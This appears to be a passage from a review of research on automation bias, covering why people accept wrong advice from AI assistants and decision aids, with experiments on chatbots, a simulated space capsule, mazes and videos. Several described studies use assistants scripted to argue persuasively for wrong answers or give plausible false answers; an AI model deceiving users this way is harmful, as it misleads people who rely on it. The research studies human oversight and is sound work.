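High initial trust may not fully explain these figures. They measure acceptance, and people may have been responding to the arguments, since a plausible argument can persuade someone who has no prior trust in its source. In the third experiment, conversations with an AI assistant persuaded people 42% of the time overall, while one-line answers from an AI assistant persuaded them only 17% of the time. If people had just been deferring to AI, the one-line answers should have worked nearly as well. In the fourth experiment, the AI advisors also wrote messages about four times as long as those of the human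 advisors and used far more mathematics.

Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four discussions of the third experiment, they switched to the assistant's answer in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting some of its false claims didn't make them warier of it on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, a reviewer can suspect one recommendation after another without coming to distrust the system, unless someone confirms the suspicions.

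### When feedback is scarce

The participants who learned from feedback received it immediately after every question, from a source they had no reason to doubt. Jones and colleagues point out that such feedback is unusual outside a laboratory. The effects of bad financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A job application written with a chatbot's help might fail because of that help, but there are many other possible reasons.

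Feedback is also least informative about systems that are nearly always right. Suppose a reviewer handles 500 recommendations from a system that is 98% reliable and later learns the outcome of one in ten. On average, they will learn of one error. If the system's reliability then dropped to 94%, the next 500 would reveal about three errors, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Some decisions may have no correct answer to learn from. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker who comes to a fork in thick fog with a storm approaching. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The tool is right about the distance, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. It is hard to say whether the hiker trusted the tool too much, since waiting for the fog to clear might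 have been the better choice. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration works for well-defined problems and that researchers have stretched it to cover decisions where people don't yet know their options or even their goals. An AI system may also change what its user wants, which would change the standard for judging its advice.

Their argument has little bearing on cases in which a reviewer accepts a plainly wrong recommendation, because there was a correct answer to whether *Varghese* existed and to how many pills a doctor meant to prescribe. It matters more when people ask a chatbot what they should do with their lives.

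### Knowing the error rate but not the errors

Even where answers are clear and feedback is plentiful, calibrated trust may not help a reviewer catch mistakes. A reviewer who knows only that a system is right 90% of the time does best by accepting every recommendation, including the wrong ones. If they reject one in ten at random to match the error rate, they will mostly reject good advice.

In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the helpful assistant was right four times out of four, then argued for a wrong answer on the final question. Among people who had received feedback showing the correct answers, 67% gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of those without feedback. People reasonably learned that the assistant was reliable, but this apparently made them more vulnerable to its first mistake.

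Lee and See add two further requirements because a single level of trust isn't enough. Trust has good resolution if it changes in proportion to changes in the system's capability. It has high specificity if it applies to a particular function or situation instead of the whole system. Suppose a system gets 78 of 80 routine cases and 12 of 20 unusual ones right, making it 90% reliable overall. A reviewer who is right on 15 of the 20 unusual cases should accept the system's advice on the routine ones and use their own judgment on the rest. They will then get 93 cases right instead of 90, provided they can tell which cases are unusual.

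Some evidence suggests that people can use signals like this. Lee and See report that training helped air traffic controllers match their trust to how reliable a decision aid was in different situations. In another experiment, a display used brightness to show how reliable each source of information was, and people gave the reliable sources more weight. Plant operators who saw one automatic controller fail didn't lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently. An AI system could display its confidence in each recommendation, but this only helps if the confidence is lower when the system is wrong.

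Reviewers can also use what they already know. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90% confident in their own answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept an AI's argument when it was true than when it was false. At 50% confidence, the difference was only about one point. Even confident people were no better at telling true from false when they saw only a one-line answer, so they seem to have needed an argument they could test. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. Jones and colleagues had chosen the questions partly because people often got them wrong.

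## Looking at the evidence without taking it in

People may look at contrary evidence without taking it in, which a record of their clicks alone would not reveal. This differs from the failures covered so far, which are not looking at the evidence and giving it too little weight. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found signs of this in two experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology.

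### A simulated space capsule

Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits automatically. Occasionally a valve or sensor failed and an alarm turned red. The participant had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the matching repair from a menu. The alarm turned green if the repair was right and otherwise stayed red. As side jobs, participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

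An automated aid proposed a diagnosis as soon as the alarm came on. Participants could test the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent changes, but each reading was hidden until they clicked on it, and then it appeared for 10 seconds. Manzey and colleagues had worked out in advance which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis, so they could tell from the software's log of clicks exactly how much of the necessary evidence each person had opened. A diagnosis usually took two to four readings to test, though for the hardest faults participants also had to adjust the system and see how it responded.

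### Most of those who erred had checked

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students spent a four-and-a-half-hour session learning the system and how to diagnose its faults by hand. On the second day, 14 of them continued without help, while 42 got one of three versions of the aid. The simplest version only named the fault. Another also listed the steps for dealing with it, and the most automated version carried out those steps itself once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid then correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row before it got one wrong.

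Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. The share was 43% with the simplest version of the aid, 50% with the intermediate one and 36% with the most automated one, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so students with this training could evidently interpret the readings.

The aid still helped on balance. Students without it correctly diagnosed about 91% of the other 18 faults over the same period, while students with it correctly diagnosed nearly all of them. Over all 19 faults, students averaged about 1.7 wrong diagnoses without the aid and 0.4 with it.

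While the aid was working properly, the students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, and this figure didn't fall over time. It should have fallen if they had been saving effort in the way that Mosier and Skitka described. They did stop opening some readings that were useful but not essential. They also checked slightly less thoroughly when checking was harder, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. Students with the most automated version of the aid skipped the most steps on the complex faults, mainly adjustments to the system, but they were no more likely than the others to follow the wrong diagnosis.

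Of the 18 students who followed the AI's recommendation, 11 had opened every reading they needed to tell that it was wrong. The other seven had left at least one unopened.

The time students spent on each reading suggests why some missed the aid's mistake. While the aid was right, the students who would later catch its mistake took about as long as those who would miss it. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the mistake slowed down sharply, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues inferred that the students who missed it had looked at the readings without processing them. If they had noticed the conflict and decided to side with the aid, they would probably have paused.

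This inference has two gaps. The comparison of times included the seven students who hadn't checked fully, so it doesn't isolate the 11 who had. A student who noticed the conflict and instantly dismissed it wouldn't have slowed down either. Manzey and colleagues considered the evidence inconclusive and ran a second experiment to find out what people had actually seen.

### Asking people what they had seen

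The second experiment used 88 new students, all with the most automated version of the aid. Students had to pass a 45-minute test of their diagnostic skills to take part, according to *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), a first report of the same experiment. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The student then had to say what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and how the critical readings compared with each other. The students had expected five half-hour blocks, so they couldn't prepare for the questions.

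Only 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and six of them hadn't opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of these couldn't correctly report what the readings showed. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low, and the fourth couldn't say how two readings compared. The fifth described the conflict accurately but had followed the aid anyway and couldn't clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four couldn't recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

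The three mistaken reports gave the nitrogen flow as normal, which is what the students would have seen if the aid had been right. The students may have misread the figure because they expected it to be normal, or they may not have taken it in and only inferred it when someone asked. In both cases, they did not notice that the figure contradicted the aid.

But the questions tested memory as well as awareness. Mumaw and Billman warn in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that asking people after the event can miss things they were aware of at the time. A student might have noticed the low flow, dismissed it as a quirk and then misremembered it. This is possible, though it seems unlikely because the questions came immediately. The students who caught the mistake also had a better reason to remember the low flow, since it was why they had rejected the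 diagnosis. Their good recall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that everyone who noticed the low flow would remember it.

There were also very few errors to analyze. Four out of five people is a large share, but the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under a third to nearly all. The 11 students in the first experiment who checked fully and still erred provide some further support, though nobody asked them what they had seen.

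When people check less thoroughly, looking without seeing may be a minor cause of error. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, gave an earlier version of the capsule task to 23 students, who opened only about 60% of the relevant readings on average. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it. About 80% of those who followed it had skipped part of the check, and the other 20% had opened everything they needed. Skipped checks explain a larger share of the errors there than in the later experiments, where they explain 7 of 18 and 6 of 11. When people check diligently, skipping causes fewer errors, so inattentive checking can account for a larger share of those that remain.

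These results also complicate Skitka's conclusion that people who obeyed a computer against the gauges had cut their search short. Skitka based that conclusion on written scenarios that spelled out the conflict, which ruled out both not looking at the gauges and looking inattentively. Some of the students in the joystick task may therefore have glanced at the gauges without taking in what they showed.

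### Inattentional blindness

Manzey and colleagues compare their finding to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris asked people to follow part of the action in a video, and almost half did not notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. People can also miss things that matter to them. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, describes a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers missed a gun on the dashboard.

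The comparison is only partly apt, because people watching the video had no reason to look for a gorilla, whereas the students opened the nitrogen reading to check it. The Spanair flight 5022 accident is a closer parallel. Mumaw and Billman cite it as a case where a visual check of the flaps before takeoff did not reveal that they were set incorrectly. The crew had a reason to look at the flap setting, but they also strongly expected it to be correct.

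Expectations may also explain why the students without an aid did so well. They had to use the readings to work out what was wrong, which is hard to do without taking them in. A student with an aid already had an answer and needed only to confirm it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* makes a similar point about guidewires that doctors accidentally leave inside patients. Radiologists find these obvious when searching for them, but easily miss them when concentrating on something else.

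*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) reports results that also fit this account. Participants used a reliable aid for a similar process-control task until it either stopped giving advice without warning or gave wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. If people had only grown rusty or generally inattentive, losing the advice should have hurt them about as much. People who lose it at least know they have to find the answer themselves. However, some of those who got wrong advice may have accepted it without looking at anything else, so this result supports the effort account about equally well.

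### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

Mumaw and Billman describe an experiment by Sarter and colleagues in which 20 airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. At one point the experimenters put the autopilot in a mode that would keep the aircraft from descending when it was supposed to. Four pilots made sure the right mode was on in time. Of the other 16, nine looked directly at the display showing the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

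These nine pilots may not have registered which mode the display showed, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what it meant for the descent. Mumaw and Billman leave both possibilities open, since the modes are complicated and pilots don't always understand them fully. Lack of understanding explains the capsule results less well, because the students had trained on those specific faults and nearly all the unaided students diagnosed the critical one correctly. The pilots also weren't responding to a recommendation, so their behavior is weaker evidence about why people accept advice, though it does show that experts can look at a crucial piece of information and not act on it.

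Pilots can look at a display without paying attention to it, for example because they are listening to a complicated radio message or thinking about a vacation. UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?* describes an experiment by Casner and Schooler, who asked 16 commercial pilots to monitor a routine, mostly automated simulated flight. They found that long periods of monitoring were draining, that interruptions also caused lapses in attention, and that the pilots' minds wandered even when nothing interrupted them.

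Mind-wandering is a natural explanation for lapses on a long, quiet flight, but a weaker one for lapses in the capsule experiments. Mumaw and Billman note that pilots can partly suppress it when they expect a short, important period of monitoring. The students faced such a period when a red alarm came on with a running clock. They may instead have been attending to the carbon dioxide log and the icon, which they still had to deal with while checking a diagnosis. Neither capsule experiment varied these side jobs, so they can't show whether the students would have seen more with less to do.

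Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* that people can look at something and fail to see it in several different ways, which experiments can distinguish. The capsule experiments weren't designed to tell these apart. A student who never perceived the nitrogen figure, one who misread it, and one who saw it and immediately lost track of it could all have given the same wrong answer.

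### What an early failure teaches

In the second capsule experiment, half the students saw the aid make a mistake at the very start of the session. Two of these 44 students (4.5%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44 (20.5%), who had seen no earlier mistake. Manzey and colleagues also varied how many correct diagnoses came just before the final one. The table shows how many students in each group followed the wrong diagnosis.

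| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Mistake at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Manzey and colleagues expected a long run of correct diagnoses to make people more careless, but it had no reliable effect. Among students who had seen no mistake, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. This is some evidence against the idea that people check less carefully with repetition, but the numbers are small, and a laboratory session lasts hours, whereas operators use the same system for months or years.

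The early mistake affected checking for longer than it affected trust. Students in the longer sessions rated their trust in the aid before each block and at the end. Trust dropped sharply after the early mistake and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who had seen the early mistake opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't, and this gap showed no sign of closing as trust recovered. If trust alone had determined how much people checked, the gap should have narrowed.

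Manzey and colleagues conclude that this persistent checking made errors less likely, but the table only weakly supports that. They compared trust and checking in the students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, and in those groups the early mistake made almost no difference to how many students made the final error (two against three). Nearly all of the benefit came from students who met the second mistake after only five correct diagnoses. The protection may therefore fade even while people keep opening the readings, as one would expect if they gradually paid less attention to them. But with so few errors, this pattern could also be chance.

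The students could learn from the early mistake because the capsule's alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. Many systems give no such signal. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, for example, chatbots misled people who received no feedback.

People who have experienced one kind of failure also seem to guard against that kind but not others. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, half of the students trained with an aid that twice failed to raise an alarm, and the experimenter made sure they knew about it. The others were only told that failures might occur. When the aid later missed a fault, 18% of the students who had experienced missed alarms failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the others. That one failure was enough to teach the second group, whose figure fell to 22% at the next missed alarm. But the students who had trained with missed alarms checked the aid's diagnoses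 no more thoroughly than the others, and were just as likely to follow a wrong one. Bahner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system any more closely when no alarm was showing.

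## When accepting doubtful advice is the sensible choice

Accepting a recommendation that seems wrong can be a reviewer's best choice, even when the recommendation does turn out to be wrong. Reviewers often suspect recommendations that are correct, and checking takes time they could spend on something else. Saving effort this way may be a good policy over hundreds of decisions, even though it looks like a bias when it leads to a mistake.

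### How much a suspicion is worth

Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer suspects 70% of its wrong recommendations and 15% of its right ones. Out of 2,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong, and the reviewer suspects 70 of them. The other 1,900 are right, and the reviewer suspects 285 of them. The system is therefore right in 285 of the 355 cases the reviewer suspects, or about 80%.

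Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same result. The chance that a suspect recommendation is wrong is

(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 0.20

The suspicion raises the chance of an error from 5% to 20%, but most suspicions are still false alarms because right recommendations are so much more common than wrong ones. If every decision has only two options, a reviewer who accepts every recommendation will be right 95% of the time, while one who overrides every suspect recommendation will be right only 84%.

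For a reviewer with these instincts, a recommendation they suspect is probably wrong only if the system is wrong more than about 18% of the time. At that error rate, the reviewer suspects about as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

Even then, "more likely than not" is the right threshold only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. When the odds are four to one that a suspect recommendation is right, the reviewer should still reject it if following bad advice would do more than about four times as much harm as rejecting good advice. The difference in harm was larger than that for Brooke Levitt, the nurse who doubted the order for 39 pills. Giving the pills nearly killed the patient, whereas holding them back while she asked someone would probably have done little harm.

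### When a check pays for itself

Levitt could have asked a colleague, and most reviewers likewise have some way to check before they decide. Checking is worthwhile if

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M > c

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, given everything the reviewer already knows. If it is wrong, d is the chance that a check will catch the error, and L is the loss the reviewer avoids by catching it. Checking can also do harm, because the reviewer may misread the evidence. If the recommendation is right, f is the chance that a check will lead the reviewer to override it, and M is the resulting loss. The value of the resources used by the check is c, measured in the same units as the losses.

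Suppose a check catches 60% of errors (d = 0.6) and wrongly rejects 2% of good advice (f = 0.02). Accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice loses 100, and carrying out the check counts as a loss of 2. If the chance of error is 5%, checking prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 from bad advice but adds an average loss of 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9 from rejecting good advice. The net gain of 1.1 is less than the 2 lost by checking, so the reviewer should accept the advice without checking. If the chance of error is 10%, the net gain is 6 − 1.8 = 4.2, and the reviewer should check. The break-even point is an error chance of about 6.5%.

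These numbers are invented, but assuming that people catch 60% of errors isn't too pessimistic. In Manzey and colleagues' first capsule experiment, students opened nearly all the readings they needed, yet only 24 of the 42 who had an aid caught its wrong diagnosis.

A suspicion raises p, so it can change the answer. The table shows the rule applied to the same reviewer, assuming checks work equally well with or without a suspicion. The first and last rows use the system that is wrong 5% of the time.

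| Situation | Chance of error | Gain from errors caught | Loss from good advice rejected | Net gain | Best choice if a check costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suspicion | 2% | 1.1 | 2.0 | −0.9 | Accept |
| First example | 5% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | Accept |
| Second example | 10% | 6.0 | 1.8 | 4.2 | Check |
| Suspicion | 20% | 11.8 | 1.6 | 10.2 | Check |

Checking recommendations that arouse no suspicion would do more harm than good here, even if it took no effort. Once the reviewer suspects an error, checking is better than overriding immediately, and is worthwhile even if it takes five times the usual effort. The calculation therefore does little to justify accepting a suspect recommendation without checking when a check would be easy.

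Accepting a suspect recommendation without checking makes sense if the check has a serious downside, such as taking an hour while a patient deteriorates. It also makes sense if the check would miss most errors. If it would catch only 15% of them, the net gain after a suspicion falls to about 1.4, which is again less than the burden of checking. Levitt's barcode scan could never have revealed that the order itself was wrong, but she had a better check available, which was to ask someone what dose the doctor had meant.

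### Judging people against the best rate of checking

An operator can miss a fault even when checking often enough. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that before researchers call an operator complacent, they must work out how often an ideal operator would check and show that the real one checked less often.

Even an ideal operator misses some faults. Suppose a fault shows on a display for one minute and then disappears, and the operator has so much else to watch that they do best by checking that display once every five minutes. They will miss about four out of five such faults.

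Working out how often people should check automation requires estimating what they lose by taking attention away from other tasks. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which people handled several tasks, one of them automated. In this model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was, so higher reliability alone did not justify watching it less.

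By that standard, people in an earlier experiment who had constant, highly reliable automation used their attention inefficiently, but they became more efficient as the session went on. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so something else probably explains their poor monitoring. They may have needed time to learn to handle the tasks at once.

Moray and Inagaki also had a moral objection to the word "complacency". *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as saying that calling people complacent blames them for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". If the evidence takes ten minutes to find, for example, a better design could shorten the check far more than a warning to be vigilant would.

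The same article describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to replace the label by asking whether the person perceived the risk and, if so, whether they decided to tolerate it. Someone who tolerates a risk has weighed it, well or badly, while someone who never perceived it has not, even if they acted exactly as they would have after weighing it carefully.

### Mazes and money

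Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh costs and benefits, often unconsciously, when they decide whether to check an AI's answer. They can engage with the task, by doing it themselves or verifying the answer, or they can rely on the AI. On this account, they choose whichever seems to offer the better return on their effort, so accepting wrong advice is partly a strategic choice rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking.

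Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, either a highlighted path through the maze or a list of directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could spot the mistake.

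People who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the path made no reliable difference on either size. Highlighting did reduce how often people accepted wrong answers on hard mazes (50 by 50), where solving the maze alone takes far more work than following a highlighted line. The written directions took a lot of work to trace and were no better than no explanation. In the most obvious version, the highlighting turned blue after the path crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

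This may explain why many earlier experimenters found that explanations didn't stop people from accepting wrong advice. An explanation doesn't make checking easier if reading it takes about as much effort as solving the problem. The highlighted paths were unusually helpful because they always revealed the error to anyone who looked. Many real explanations show only which features influenced an AI's answer, and a reviewer can study those at length without learning whether the answer is right.

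In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes, earning 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. A rough calculation suggests this was sensible. The AI was wrong on about one maze in four or five, so perfect checking could add at most about 12 cents per maze at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower one. The standard pay in these experiments was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so those gains equal about half a minute's pay at the higher rate and less than a second's at the lower one. Nobody can check a 50-by-50 maze in under a second, so a participant who cared only about money should have accepted the AI's answers when the bonus was 1 cent.

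Marcoccia and colleagues found a weaker response to money, perhaps because people can solve a maze on the screen by trying harder but often can't recall a forgotten detail of a film that way.

If people check advice more when checking is easier or better paid, that doesn't show they check as much as they should, because a person who is too lazy would do the same. The argument can also become circular, since a researcher can call any acceptance rational by supposing that checking must have felt like too much effort. To avoid this, researchers need to measure separately how burdensome people find the effort.

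In their fifth experiment, with 76 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much people value explanations that make an AI's advice easier to check. Participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The offer changed after each choice to find the point at which they valued the two options equally. On medium mazes, where 100 credits were worth 10 cents, people gave up about 19 more credits, or nearly 2 cents, for a highlighted path than for written directions, which took more effort to check. The experiment shows that people value easier checking, but not whether they check as much as they should.

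### Long videos and short ones

Checking an answer against a video takes longer if the video is longer. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people nine questions each about the Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the *Titan* submersible. They randomly gave people either short videos (under a minute) or long ones (one to five minutes) that contained the answers. Some people had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed the videos. For some of those with the assistant, it was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible but false answers in the third.

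In that third round, people with long videos answered 51.3% of the questions by asking the deceptive assistant without watching the relevant part of the video, compared with 39.7% for people with short videos. The gap was similar when the assistant remained helpful (58.8% compared with 42.3%), which fits the cost-benefit account. However, the long and short videos had different content and questions, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

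For people with long videos, relying on the helpful assistant saved a good deal of time with almost no loss of accuracy. Those who had the assistant and didn't watch the relevant part of the video were right about 85% of the time, compared with 86.2% for those who had no assistant and watched it. By the third round, people with the helpful assistant were finishing 37% faster than those without one.

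The same policy failed badly when the assistant began giving false answers. People who hadn't watched the relevant part were then right only about 20% of the time, but their confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5.

Some people seem to have become suspicious. With short videos, participants asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part on 15.7% of questions when the assistant was deceptive, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful. With long videos, the increase was smaller, from 9.9% to 13.8%. This is consistent with people following up their suspicions more often when checking takes less effort, though Møller and colleagues did not record who was suspicious but did not check. Image-search experiments test more directly whether the effort of looking determines what people accept.

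### Why second-guessing a reliable aid can backfire

Someone who knows that an aid is right 80% of the time may feel that they ought to reject about a fifth of its advice. Psychologists call a similar habit probability matching. When people repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on, one of which comes on 70% of the time, many choose that light on about 70% of their guesses. They will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but they would be right 70% of the time if they always chose the more frequent light.

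Matching an aid's reliability lowers accuracy for the same reason that the imagined reviewer lost accuracy by rejecting one recommendation in ten at random. The loss grows with the number of options. If an aid is right 80% of the time, a person who accepts 80% of its advice at random will be right 68% of the time when there are two options. With four options, such as the exits of a maze, the figure falls to about 65%, because a person who rejects a wrong exit still has to guess among the other three.

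Patton cites several studies in which people and automation together were less accurate than the automation alone, because people rejected correct recommendations. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which an aid partly made up for the effects of time pressure, but people using it still did worse than the aid would have done alone. These results don't prove that people were matching probabilities. They may have been acting on genuine suspicions that were too often wrong, as in the example above, where overriding every suspect recommendation cut accuracy from 95% to 84%.

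Researchers can mistake sensible acceptance for carelessness. Zhang and colleagues had 36 students sort shapes by whether they looked more like a circle or an ellipse, in some sessions with advice from an aid that was right 82% of the time. They excluded four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when this aid was wrong, because they judged that these students weren't actively engaged. That may be true, but a student who was less than 82% accurate on the difficult shapes would have done better by following the aid every time than by ignoring it.

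Following an aid makes less sense as its reliability falls. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that when an aid is less than about 70–75% reliable, people may do worse with it than without it. This threshold is rough because it must depend on how well people do alone. An aid that is right 65% of the time could still help someone who would otherwise guess between two options. Zhang and colleagues also note that people often keep using poor aids to save attention for other tasks, which may be reasonable if those tasks matter more.

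### Where the argument fails

A reviewer can weigh costs and benefits sensibly and still make the wrong choice by misjudging the chance of error. In the example above, the decision to check depended on whether that chance was 5% or 10%, which is hard to judge from experience. A system that is wrong 10% of the time has about a one in eight chance of getting 20 recommendations in a row right.

Telling people how reliable a system is doesn't always help them judge it accurately. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which people heard that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was 75% reliable for everyone. Those who heard 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, even though the second group had been told the truth. Those who heard the inflated figure of 90% gave more accurate estimates. People who underestimate an aid will tend to check it too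 much, so misjudging its reliability doesn't always lead people to accept too much of its advice.

A good record can also mislead. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss on a railway near Doncaster, England. Earlier that day, a team of track workers had walked back from their work site safely without having the line closed to trains, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch. One safe walk was very weak evidence about the risk, and the workers later agreed that complacency had played a part.

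Even an accurate estimate of an assistant's reliability can suddenly become out of date. In the video experiment, the deceptive assistant for long videos went from 96% accurate in the second round to 10% in the third. The share of questions that people answered by asking it, without watching the relevant part of the video, fell only from 53.6% to 51.3%.

Reviewers also often bear the full cost of checking, while most of the loss from an error falls on a patient, a client or a passenger. Suppose the chance of error is 10%, as in the second example, but the reviewer bears only a tenth of any loss. A check that costs 2 then brings a gain of 4.2 for everyone together but only 0.42 for the reviewer, which is less than the check costs. Accepting is therefore the sensible choice for the reviewer but a bad one for everyone else. The cost-benefit account can explain this behavior without justifying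 it.

The calculation also changes if a rare error would be serious. If the chance of error is 1% and the other figures stay the same, checking does slightly more harm than good. But if the loss from an undetected error is 10,000 instead of 100, the same check is worth about 58, or 29 times its cost. Zhang and colleagues warn that failures can have more severe consequences when a system is highly reliable, because people stop monitoring it. A reviewer who relaxes because mistakes are rare therefore overlooks that each mistake may do more harm.

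Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to high-stakes decisions, where people may weigh a possible loss differently. Their participants never had more than 50 cents at stake on any maze.

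## Seeing the conflict and deferring anyway

Some reviewers check a recommendation, see that the evidence contradicts it, and accept it anyway. Laziness and inattention don't explain this, since they made the effort to check and noticed the conflict. One student in the second capsule experiment seems to have done this, but a single case is weak evidence that it happens often. Experiments in which people commit to their own judgment before acting on the advice are more informative.

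Jovchevski and colleagues rely on two studies. In the first, by Klingbeil and colleagues, people looked at a stranger's past choices in a game and then decided whether to cooperate with that stranger. Of those who judged that the stranger very likely wouldn't cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labeled as AI-generated encouraged them to. Advice labeled as coming from an expert had no significant effect, so the supposed source evidently mattered.

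In the second study, by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in samples, with and without help from an AI system. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, they dropped their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. Switching improved 29 of these estimates and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other 38. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more common.

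Neither experiment shows that people thought the advice was wrong at the moment they accepted it. Someone who expects a stranger to cheat and then hears otherwise from a source they respect may change their mind. To rule this out, experimenters would have to ask participants for a second judgment after the advice and before the decision. Rosbach and colleagues also didn't account for how confident the pathologists were, and an unsure pathologist might sensibly defer to a system with a good record. The switches did more harm than good, but a split of 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance.

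Jovchevski and colleagues reply that low confidence doesn't always excuse deference. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows the system's data include too few people with irregular incomes, but follows its rating because it has usually been right. The officer has clearly made a mistake, but only because they knew of a weakness that applied to this case. Nothing suggests that the pathologists had such knowledge.

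### A different failing from negligence

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who defer in this way fail morally in a different way from people who don't check. A doctor who never looks at a scan is negligent. But suppose a radiologist notices that a lung nodule has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, both warning signs of cancer, and still discharges the patient after the system classifies the nodule as benign. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, this radiologist's failing is epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of whose judgment it is.

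Part of the objection is that radiologists who defer to the system give up their autonomy, because they act against their own belief that the patient needs more tests. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this doesn't apply to someone who sincerely thinks the system is more likely to be right. But they argue that anyone who keeps abandoning correct judgments for wrong advice, without coming to trust the system less, may no longer be revising their beliefs in response to evidence. That seems fair only if the person finds out about the errors, and many reviewers rarely do.

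One reason to keep a person in charge of life-and-death decisions is to have someone weigh the reasons that apply to each case. A radiologist who discharges a patient and says "the nodule looked bad, but the system is usually right" has given a reason for trusting the system, not for discharging that patient. Jovchevski and colleagues find this more troubling than the same error by a machine with explicit authority to decide, because the radiologist was there to exercise judgment.

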